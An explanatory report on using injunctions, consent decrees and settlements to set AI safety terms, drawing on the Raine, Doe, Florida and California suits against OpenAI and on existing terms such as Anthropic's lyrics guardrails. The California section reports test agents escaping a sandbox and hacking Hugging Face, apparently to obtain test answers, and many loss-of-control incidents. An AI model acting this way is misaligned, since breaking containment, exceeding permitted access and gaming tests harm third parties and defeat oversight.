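# Court Orders and Settlement Terms as Rules for AI Safety Behavior

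## How can a lawsuit end up telling an AI model how to behave?

Lawsuits over harmful products usually end in a payment, but a judge can also order a company to change its product, or the company can agree to change it in a settlement. Since 2025, plaintiffs and state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of the US states) have sought such changes from the developers of AI models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

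In October 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, asked a California court to order OpenAI, its developer, to make the chatbot automatically end any conversation in which self-harm or suicide methods come up. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, also requests age checks, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Families with similar suits were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

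If a court grants such a request, or OpenAI settles on those terms, the company will have to turn one line of a legal document into working software. How well that goes depends partly on the kind of document and partly on what engineers can change.

### The documents that can hold such a term

Damages are the familiar remedy, money that a court orders a defendant to pay for harm already done. The Raines also want damages. An award of damages doesn't require a company to change its product, though a company that expects more lawsuits may well choose to.

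An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing something. If the judge writes it after deciding the case, without the defendant's agreement, it is a litigated order. A judge can also issue a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the case is pending.

Many companies settle before a judge decides anything. In a private settlement, the two sides sign a contract, the plaintiff drops the case, and the terms can stay private. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits this way. One of the suits was brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died. The federal court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree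 to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they address the chatbot's behavior.

Voluntary changes are weaker still. By October 2026, Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they worried that because the company had restricted minors' access to some features voluntarily, it was not required to keep the restrictions, and a buyer could reverse them.

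A consent judgment, or consent decree, is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The parties draft it, a judge approves it, and either side can then ask that judge to enforce it. In August 2026, 51 attorneys general announced a settlement of this kind with Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook. It still needed a court's approval at that point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

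Attorneys general sometimes accept a lighter alternative called an assurance of voluntary compliance, a company's written promise to stop or change a practice. The details vary by state. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Assurance of discontinuance of prohibited act*, a court must approve the promise, and the company admits nothing by making it. Proof that the company broke the promise is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to win unless the company rebuts it. California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives a court-approved assurance the same force as a stipulated judgment (another name for a consent judgment).

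In 2024, Texas obtained an assurance from Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI to hospitals. Pieces had to explain how it calculated the accuracy figures it advertised or hire an outside auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The assurance runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's office could rescind it after one year.

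Some agencies can issue their own orders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, does so after an internal hearing or with the company's agreement. A company that breaks an FTC order faces civil penalties in federal court.

Abatement is a remedy for public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community, such as river pollution. A judge who finds a nuisance can order measures or payments to end it and repair its effects.

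| Remedy | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Judge or jury | The plaintiff who won | Usually | Until the defendant pays |
| Injunction | Judge | The party that won it | Usually | Until the date in the order, or until a court lifts it |
| Consent judgment | The parties, with a judge's approval | The parties, through the court | Usually | Often a fixed number of years |
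| Private settlement | The parties | The parties, by suing for breach of contract | Usually not | As long as the contract provides |
| Assurance of voluntary compliance | The attorney general and the company; some states require a judge's approval | The attorney general | Usually | As long as the text provides |
| Agency order | The agency, with or without the company's agreement | The agency, with help from the courts | Usually | Commonly 20 years at the FTC |
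| Abatement | Judge, or the parties in a settlement | Usually the government that sued | Usually | Until the nuisance ends or the money runs out |

### Why a company might agree to more than a judge could order

A consent judgment, also called a consent decree, can go further than a judge could after a trial. In the leading case, *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* (1986), a group of minority firefighters had sued the city for discrimination in promotions. The city agreed to a decree that included 66 immediate promotions to lieutenant, half of them for minority candidates, and percentage goals for later rounds. The firefighters' union objected that federal civil rights law forbids any "order of the court" that promotes people who were not themselves victims of discrimination, and that a consent decree is a court order like any other.

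The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It described a consent decree as part contract and part judgment, and said the duties come from the parties' agreement rather than from the statute behind the lawsuit. Even if that statute stopped a judge from imposing a term after trial, the city could still agree to it. But the decree must settle a dispute that the court has power to hear, stay within the general scope of the case, and further the aims of the law that the plaintiffs sued under. The parties cannot agree to break the law or to impose duties on anyone who has not consented.

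In an AI case, a judge who found only that a chatbot carried inadequate warnings might have little power beyond ordering better ones. The developer could still agree to age checks, outside audits and a testing program, as long as these related to the dispute. It might do so to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, or because it already planned to adopt some of these measures. The Court listed several reasons for plaintiffs to want a decree instead of a private contract: a judge can oversee the terms for years, the plaintiffs have less to prove when they seek enforcement, and disputes over what the terms mean go to one court.

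The bargain has a drawback for the plaintiffs, though. The Court, quoting an earlier case, observed that "the decree itself cannot be said to have a purpose", because the two sides had opposed purposes and the text is their compromise. A state that left a gap in its decree will struggle to fill it later with a general appeal to child safety. And if one side objects to a later amendment, the judge may not impose anything inconsistent with the underlying statute, so the extra freedom lasts only as long as both sides agree.

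### Specific terms and contempt

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) governs every injunction in the federal courts. The judge must give reasons for the order, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. All of this has to be in the order itself. The judge cannot describe the required or prohibited acts by "referring to the complaint or other document", according to the rule's text as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. The order binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone working in concert with them, if they have actual notice of it.

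Appeals courts do throw out orders on this ground. A trial judge had told Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams, and all its other women's varsity teams, while a lawsuit ran. The university raised several objections on appeal, and the Fifth Circuit needed only one of them: the order was not specific enough. (A university could keep a team in name and cut its budget to nothing. Would that count as preserving it?)

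An order to "make ChatGPT safe for teenagers" would have the same defect to a greater degree. The Raines' wording is much better, but people could still argue over whether a duty to end conversations when suicide methods "are discussed" covers a history essay, a crime novel or a nurse's question about overdoses. Rule 65(d) does not apply to their case, which is in a California court, but state courts require broadly similar clarity. So do courts that review agency orders. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the court threw out an FTC data-security order because it was too vague.

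Courts enforce injunctions and consent judgments through contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge tries to compel obedience or compensate the other side, often with daily fines. In 1966 a federal judge fined a dockworkers' union $100,000 a day for a strike that, in his view, violated an earlier decree. He did not explain precisely which acts had violated it, and the union had already asked for clarification without success. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the result in 1967 because the decree did not meet the requirements of Rule 65(d).

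A vague term in a court order can survive an appeal and still be too unclear to enforce through contempt. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), as summarized by Justia, a court may hold a party in civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The case involved creditors who had pursued a debtor for legal fees after his bankruptcy discharge, but the Court took the test from general contempt principles. Reasonable doubt about the wording is a defense, but a sincere belief that the order does not apply is not enough if the belief is unreasonable. A developer with a plausible reading of a loose term will therefore probably avoid contempt.

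### When the facts change

Plaintiffs therefore have every reason to spell things out, and then they run into the opposite problem, which is that detailed terms age.

The leading case here concerns a jail. A 1979 consent decree committed Suffolk County, which includes Boston, to building a new jail with 309 single rooms. Planners expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose, and construction had not started by 1984. A judge allowed a larger jail in 1985, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused, applying an old test under which almost nothing less than a "grievous wrong" could justify changing the decree.

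In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test for changing decrees that reform public institutions. The party seeking to modify the decree must first show a significant change in facts or law, not just that the decree has become inconvenient. New facts can qualify if they make compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it unchanged would harm the public interest. The judge then considers whether the proposed modification is suitably tailored to the new situation. A party that anticipated the change when it signed has a heavy burden to convince the judge that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply, and should still be released from the obligation.

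That last point could hurt AI developers. Everyone who signs a decree about a chatbot today knows that the models will change, so a company would struggle to argue that a new model was unforeseen. It would have a better chance with a specific surprise, such as evidence that a mandatory lockout was driving at-risk users to services with no safeguards.

It is also uncertain how far *Rufo* helps private companies. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found the lower courts divided over applying it outside institutional reform. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that institutional reform injunctions often stay in force for many years and can dictate state and local budgets. The budget concern does not apply to an AI company. A careful drafter would put a review date and an amendment procedure in the decree itself rather than rely on these cases.

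### Where a developer can change behavior

A chatbot contains no single line of code that a judge could order someone to edit. Its behavior comes from several places.

Training changes a model most deeply. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, first using huge amounts of text and then examples and ratings of good and bad answers. This shapes how the model responds even to requests nobody foresaw, but it makes a behavior more likely without guaranteeing it, and retraining takes time and money.

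System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An engineer can rewrite them in minutes. Developers also write broader rules of conduct, which they can apply through training, instructions or both. The Raines' case relies heavily on these rules. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse outright when self-harm came up with guidance to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation".

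A classifier is a separate model that sorts inputs or users into categories, such as "minor" or "at risk". The result has no effect unless the software around the chatbot acts on it, for example by blocking a reply, showing a crisis line or ending the chat. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it.

Account and age rules determine who can sign up, what a minor's account can do and what a parent can see. Ordinary software enforces most of these rules predictably, but an age check may rely on a classifier, which can misjudge a user's age.

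An outsider can inspect the account rules by opening an account. Anyone can also send the chatbot test messages and record its answers. This reveals the combined effect of everything above, but not which part produced it. Tests that use only single messages would miss a failure like the one the Raines allege, in which ChatGPT's safeguards weaken over long conversations. Some developers publish their system instructions, though an outsider cannot easily confirm that the published text is the one in use. Training data, classifier settings and the weights of closed models generally stay inside the company, so a monitor needs a right of access to see them. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can study them, but it is hard to work out a model's behavior from billions of numbers.

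### Three ways to write the term

Suppose the parties want a chatbot to stop giving people information about ways to kill themselves. They could write a prescribed feature, a term that names the exact safeguard: *when a user asks for a method of suicide, the company shall end the conversation and display the number of a crisis line.* Engineers would know what to build, and anyone with an account could check whether they built it. But because the term doesn't require a result, the company could comply while the harm continues, for example if users learn to rephrase the question or if the sudden ending leaves desperate people more alone.

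A performance standard sets a measured result and leaves open how to achieve it. With invented figures, it might read: *in a yearly test of 10,000 long conversations, half of which include a request for a method, the model shall supply one in no more than 5, and shall cut short no more than 100 of the rest.* It needs both limits because a model that refused to talk about suicide at all would never commit harmful compliance, which is answering a request that it should have declined or handled differently. That model would fail badly on over-refusal, which is declining or cutting short a request that it should have answered. The test is the hard part, because someone has to write the conversations and decide what counts as a failure. A federal judge who imposed the standard would also have to describe the test in the order itself, since Rule 65(d) does not let the judge simply point to another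 document.

The parties could also agree to a process duty, which requires testing, documentation, review or audit without requiring a particular result: *before it releases a new model, the company shall test it on long conversations about self-harm, keep the results and give them to an independent auditor.* Texas gave Pieces a duty of this type when it let the company choose between explaining its figures and hiring an auditor. Such a term holds up better than the others when the technology changes, and a breach is easy to prove, because it is simple to check whether the auditor received the results. The drawback is that a company can complete every required step and then release a model that failed the test.

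The Raines' list mixes these types. Automatic termination is a prescribed feature, and the quarterly audit is a process duty. Another item, "hard-coded refusals" that "cannot be circumvented", combines a feature with a performance standard. The second phrase permits no failures, so the first user to get around the refusals would put OpenAI in breach. To write a term that a developer could meet, a drafter would have to set a permitted failure rate, or drop the phrase and accept that some users will get around the refusals.

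## What have plaintiffs asked courts to make AI companies do?

A complaint ends with a prayer for relief, the list of what the plaintiff wants from the court. A judge need not grant any of it, and plaintiffs often ask for more than they expect to get, but the list gives both sides a starting point for settlement talks. Since 2024 the requests have expanded from filters on a chatbot popular with teenagers to limits on how OpenAI develops and tests unreleased models.

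### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that his death resulted from "prolonged abuse by AI chatbots" on the service, and that hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. Her complaint asked a federal court in Florida to make the company filter harmful content, limit its use of minors' data in training, and warn families that the product was unsuitable for children. In December 2024, two Texas families went much further and asked for the whole service to be taken offline until the company had fixed its dangers.

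Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept that argument at an early stage. Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, denied helping to design or run the product. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before any judge had ruled on the requested changes.

Kentucky brought its own suit against Character.AI that same month. The company later went bankrupt. Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets a state continue one that enforces its consumer-protection laws. The state can also enforce an order about the company's conduct, but it must wait with the other creditors to collect any money. A term about behavior may therefore be worth more than a large damages award when the developer is bankrupt.

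### What the Raines want from OpenAI

The Raines first sued in August 2025 and filed a longer complaint in October. Besides the age checks, refusals, automatic ending of conversations and audits, they want OpenAI to require a parent's consent before a minor uses ChatGPT and to alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The request for alerts follows from the account given by their law firm, Edelson PC, that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family see how much danger he was in. They also want OpenAI to display warnings about psychological dependency and stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures.

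The Raines also want OpenAI to delete models, training data and "derivatives" built from conversations with Adam and other minors, if it obtained those conversations without appropriate safeguards. This demand appears in the body of the complaint but not in its final list. It would probably be the most expensive to meet, because training spreads the influence of each conversation across the model's weights. Engineers cannot remove one teenager's chats from a trained model, so they might have to train a replacement on cleaned data. The family also asks for auditable records of where training data comes from. Without them, nobody could tell which models a deletion order would cover.

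OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that the chatbot had pointed Adam toward help more than 100 times, that he had broken the company's terms of use and bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used the chatbot.

The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its rules again in February 2025, when it removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing doesn't show that the rule change caused the increase, since a teenager in worsening distress might have written more anyway. The family also alleges that ChatGPT refused outright until an earlier change in May 2024. If so, OpenAI can hardly argue that a rule requiring refusal is impossible to build.

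The family's requests for changes to ChatGPT are vulnerable because they all depend on a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which a private plaintiff can bring only after losing money or property. The loss the Raines allege is the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus, so safeguards that would cover every ChatGPT user depend on his subscription. If OpenAI defeats this claim, the family could still win damages for Adam's death but get none of the changes.

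### An emergency order about one user

*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, includes a much narrower request. Jane Doe (a pseudonym) says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, sent them to her family and colleagues, and later threatened her life. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), OpenAI's safety systems flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologized for the inconvenience.

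Doe reported him in November. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action that she could see. In January 2026 police arrested him on felony charges including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him, and on April 8 a judge ordered his release.

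Two days later Doe applied for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hold a fuller hearing. She wanted OpenAI to cut off the man's access, make sure he had not opened new accounts, and tell her if he tried to come back. OpenAI would also have to warn the police and other possible victims if it had "any reason to believe" he was a threat, and to preserve his chat logs and give her a copy.

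OpenAI agreed to some of these requests before the hearing, which the court had scheduled for April 13. On the day Doe's lawyers gave notice, the company agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" and to take some steps against new ones. It made no commitment on the warnings or the logs. Doe's lawyers replied that a suspension meant little from a company that had already reversed one. The objection is fair because OpenAI could restore the account again without violating a court order.

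The lawyers also wrote that OpenAI could do everything they asked "without cost", which is more plausible for some requests than others. OpenAI can close a known account quickly. To warn possible victims, someone has to read months of conversations, decide whether the user is dangerous or only ranting, and work out who he is talking about. California has placed a similar duty on psychotherapists since the 1970s, but therapists have met the patients they assess. Sharing one person's private conversations with another also raises privacy problems that closing an account does not.

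### Florida moves from parental controls to model development

State attorneys general usually ask for changes that would cover every user in their state. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, assisted mass shooters and addicted minors.

The changes Florida requests are modest compared with its accusations. It wants OpenAI to stop the practices in the complaint that violate state law, and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. The only detailed request concerns children under 13. Before collecting their data, OpenAI would have to give written notice of what it collects and obtain verifiable parental consent. It would also have to let parents review the data and refuse further use, ask for no more data than an activity reasonably needs,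 and keep the data secure. These five duties closely follow the federal rule on children's online privacy, although Florida sued only under state law.

Attorney General James Uthmeier described his aim at the time as "changing the program to ensure there are parental controls", in words that Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quoted. By September he wanted much more. As Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported, he asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary one, that would:

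- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

He also repeated the June requests on children's data and on misleading statements about safety.

In the meantime, a series of incidents had come to light involving AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Florida cited agents that had broken into other companies' systems and tried to hack US government websites. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*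 (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

Florida relies on OpenAI's own public statements. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. Walker and Lotz also reported that OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause helps Florida show that pausing is feasible, but it also gives OpenAI a reply, because a court has less reason to issue an urgent order against something the company has already stopped.

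OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company would work with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". This objection has some merit, because an injunction would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, and the public would gain less from a halt at OpenAI alone than from a rule for everyone. The request about model development would also reach far beyond Florida, while the request about minors is limited to the state. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and a county-level court in Florida may hesitate to supervise research on the other side of the country.

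### California's suit over internal testing

Eight states went to court in October 2026, and Oregon followed in November. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over experiments inside the company, and its case has little to do with what ChatGPT writes to its users.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, an environment supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California says about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity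 test. They accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

OpenAI has acknowledged the attack. The dispute is over whether it should have seen the attack coming and whether it misled the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80.

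California has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the public nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties. The penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting the people misled could produce a far larger figure. Even so, the orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

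Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical reports, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. OpenAI has also announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and additional monitoring. A settlement could turn those promises into enforceable terms, much as the attorneys general hoped to do with Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors.

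California objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. This complaint would be hard to turn into a sensible order. A developer has a good reason to do this in some tests, since it can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. An order to keep every safeguard on would leave the company and the public knowing less about what the model can do. Terms about containment would fit the problem better. They could cover how strictly OpenAI isolates the test environment, who watches it, and how quickly someone can shut it down.

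### The requests side by side

Some of these requests combine several kinds of term, and a few are still too general to fit any of them.

| Case | Requested term | How it is written | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Filter harmful content; warn families | Prescribed features | Settled in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| *Raine* | Verify ages; provide parental controls; end conversations about suicide methods | Prescribed features | Pending in late 2026 |
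| *Raine* | Refusals that users cannot circumvent | Prescribed feature with a performance standard of zero failures | Pending in late 2026 |
| *Raine* | Quarterly audits; records of data sources | Process duties | Pending in late 2026 |
| *Doe* | Block one user and any new accounts | Prescribed feature for one person | OpenAI agreed to suspend the account before the April 2026 hearing |
| *Doe* | Warn police and possible victims | Process duty | No commitment from OpenAI before the hearing |
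| Florida, complaint | Five conditions on collecting data from children under 13 | Mostly process duties | Filed June 2026 |
| Florida, motion | No minors on ChatGPT | Performance standard of zero failures | Filed September 2026 |
| Florida, motion | No first-person language | Prescribed feature | Filed September 2026 |
| Florida, motion | No new models without independent guardrails | Unclear; a process duty if it means outside review | Filed September 2026 |
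| California | Stop the unlawful practices; abate the nuisance | Too general to classify | Filed November 2026 |

### Which requests could a court test?

A request is precise enough if two people who disagree about the case could run the same check and get the same answer. The Raines' request for quarterly audits meets this test, at least on whether the audits took place. So do requests for parental controls and for the suspension of an account that OpenAI can already identify. An order based on Florida's objection to first-person language would also be easy to test, since anyone can send the chatbot messages and look for the word "I", but it would need exceptions for tasks such as helping a user write a cover letter.

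Several other requests sound precise but don't specify an acceptable error rate. Florida wants no minors on ChatGPT, but OpenAI cannot see who is typing. It has to rely on documents, which many adults will not want to upload, or on a classifier that estimates age. Suppose there are 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each group. It would let in 5,000 minors and lock out 45,000 adults. Stricter settings would catch more minors but also exclude more adults. A workable order would have to limit both kinds of error, or at least name the age check OpenAI must use and excuse its errors. Doe's request that OpenAI "ensure" that one man has no new accounts has the same problem on a smaller scale, because he could borrow a phone or sign up under another name.

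Even Florida's detailed request about children under 13 omits a limit in the federal privacy rule, which covers only services directed at children and operators who actually know that a user is under 13. The state alleges that children can enter a false date of birth, and that OpenAI starts collecting data from people who have no account. Read literally, the order would put OpenAI in breach each time a 12-year-old lied about her age, however careful the company had been. A judge could fix this by adding the federal rule's knowledge requirement, though that would also give OpenAI a reason not to check users' ages too closely.

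Other requests leave key terms undefined. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the guardrails that Florida wants as "third-party", which leaves open who chooses the third party and whether it can veto a release. It is also unclear whether a small update to an existing model counts as developing a new one. The ban on prolonging conversations depends on the company's purpose, since a follow-up question can be a way to keep a user talking or part of good tutoring. A drafter could base the ban on observable behavior instead, for example by requiring the chatbot to stop asking questions once a user has said goodbye.

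Some requests are too general for any judge to adopt as written. Florida asks for a ban on the unlawful "acts and practices set forth above", meaning the preceding 80 pages of its complaint. Florida's procedural rule, like the federal one, doesn't allow an order to define the banned acts by referring to the complaint, so a judge would have to spell them out. A judge would have to do the same for California's request to stop unlawful practices. Government lawyers often begin with general language and propose exact terms once they have seen the company's records, but California alleges that it has seen very few of OpenAI's. According to passages of the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

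Nobody outside OpenAI can watch its internal experiments, so any order in the California case would need a monitor with access to the test environments and their logs. A court could then set some measurable terms, such as a maximum time between an agent's escape and its detection. A cap on the number of escapes would be harder to write. The state cites two figures, more than 80 incidents and 27, so the parties would probably first have to agree on what counts as losing control of an agent. Otherwise OpenAI could meet the cap by classifying fewer events as escapes.

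## What terms about AI behavior are already in force?

Several companies are, or were until recently, under legal terms about how their AI systems behave. The terms come from disputes over song lyrics, housing ads, shoplifting, hospital software, charity law, fake reviews and sexualized images. They show what lawyers and engineers have been able to write down as requirements and how compliance could be checked afterwards, though none were written with a case like the Raines' in mind.

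| Term | Kind of document | Who checks | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its guardrails on lyrics | Court-approved agreement in a lawsuit | The music publishers | The complaint procedure runs until the lawsuit ends |
| Meta narrows gaps in who sees housing ads | Settlement entered as a judgment | Guidehouse, an outside reviewer | Until June 27, 2026 |
| Rite Aid stops using facial recognition | FTC order, by consent | The FTC | Five-year ban, agreed in 2023 |
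| Pieces explains its accuracy figures | Assurance of voluntary compliance | Texas, or an auditor | Five years from 2024, unless Texas rescinds it |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases | Agreement with California, with a parallel statement from Delaware | The two attorneys general | In California, until both sides agree to end it |
| Rytr stops selling a review-writing service | FTC order, by consent | The FTC | December 2024 to December 2025 |
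| Grok stops repeating a false claim | Preliminary injunction, Hamburg | The group it concerned | Until a court lifts or replaces it |
| Grok stops undressing people in images | Preliminary injunction, Amsterdam | The nonprofit that sued | Until a court lifts or replaces it |

### Anthropic's guardrails on song lyrics

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic for copying lyrics to train its Claude models and reproducing them in Claude's answers. They later asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to stop training future models on unauthorized copies.

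At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the parties settle the first part themselves, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). Five weeks later they had a stipulation, an agreement that both sides of a lawsuit file with the court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails in current products and apply consistent ones to new models. Anthropic can change how the guardrails work as long as the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". This is a sensible way to keep the terms from becoming outdated, because engineers can replace an output filter with something better without going back to the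 judge.

The publishers check whether Claude still reproduces their lyrics and can notify Anthropic in writing if it does. Anthropic must investigate promptly, and the publishers must cooperate. Anthropic must then send a detailed reply that either explains when and how it will fix the problem or states clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the court to step in on an expedited basis.

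Settling disputes by letter suits lyrics because anyone can ask Claude for a song and compare the answer with the published words. A dispute over whether a chatbot handled a suicidal teenager well would be much harder to settle this way.

The stipulation doesn't describe the guardrails or record how well they worked in January 2025, so it would be hard to prove that a later version was materially worse. If the publishers found Claude reproducing a verse, Anthropic could reply that the old guardrails wouldn't have blocked it either. The parties could have set a baseline when they signed by recording how often Claude reproduced the 500 songs listed in the complaint. Neither side has to publish the notices and replies, so outsiders can't judge the stipulation's effect.

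The publishers did less well on the issues the judge had to decide. In March 2025 Lee denied the injunction on training, finding the request too broad and the evidence of irreparable harm too weak. That month she also dismissed most of their other claims, with permission to amend them. The publishers had not established that users infringed their copyrights or that Anthropic knew of any infringement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025). She later allowed an amended claim that Anthropic profits from users' infringement because the publishers now alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests their lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

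Anthropic gave up little in the stipulation because it had already built the guardrails. A promise to keep an existing safeguard still has value, and the attorneys general had no such promise in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

### A percentage target for Meta's housing ads

The US Justice Department's agreement with Meta is the clearest early example of a settlement that sets a statistical target for an algorithm. The department sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta's ad system discriminated in housing, and the two sides settled within a week. The department alleged, among other things, that even when an advertiser chose a broad audience, Meta's algorithm could still deliver the ad disproportionately to people of one sex or race.

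The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, it narrows the gap between the users who are eligible to see an ad, given the advertiser's choices, and the users who actually see it. The system covers sex and estimated race or ethnicity. (Meta has to estimate race because it doesn't ask users for it.)

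Meta measures the gap with a statistic called Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest share of one distribution that would have to move to make it match another. If every move between groups counts equally, the variance for one ad is

V = ½ × Σ |aᵢ − eᵢ|

where eᵢ is the share of group *i* in the eligible audience and aᵢ is its share in the actual audience. Suppose half of the eligible users are women, but women make up 62 percent of those who see the ad. The variance is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12 percent.

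Each target sets a maximum variance and the share of ads that must stay within it. For example, by the end of 2023, 91.7 percent of covered ads had to have a variance by sex of 10 percent or less. The targets tightened in stages. They applied separately to ads shown at least 300 times and ads shown more than 1,000 times, so they did not cover ads shown fewer than 300 times.

The parties agreed on these numbers in January 2023, about six months after the settlement, when Meta had developed the system and the U.S. Department of Justice had examined it. The department told the judge that the agreement also extended the settlement to June 2026. Setting the numbers after the system is built solves a problem that the Raines' lawyers will face, which is how to choose an acceptable failure rate before anyone knows what the engineers can achieve.

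Every four months Meta filed a compliance report, and a consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked it as the independent reviewer. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets from January to August 2023 and again from January to August 2024. One of Guidehouse's tables lists the targets for estimated race and ethnicity as a variance of 10 percent or less on 80.1 percent of ads, and 5 percent or less on 56.8 percent. Meta reported 81.3 and 58.8 percent, and Guidehouse calculated the same figures.

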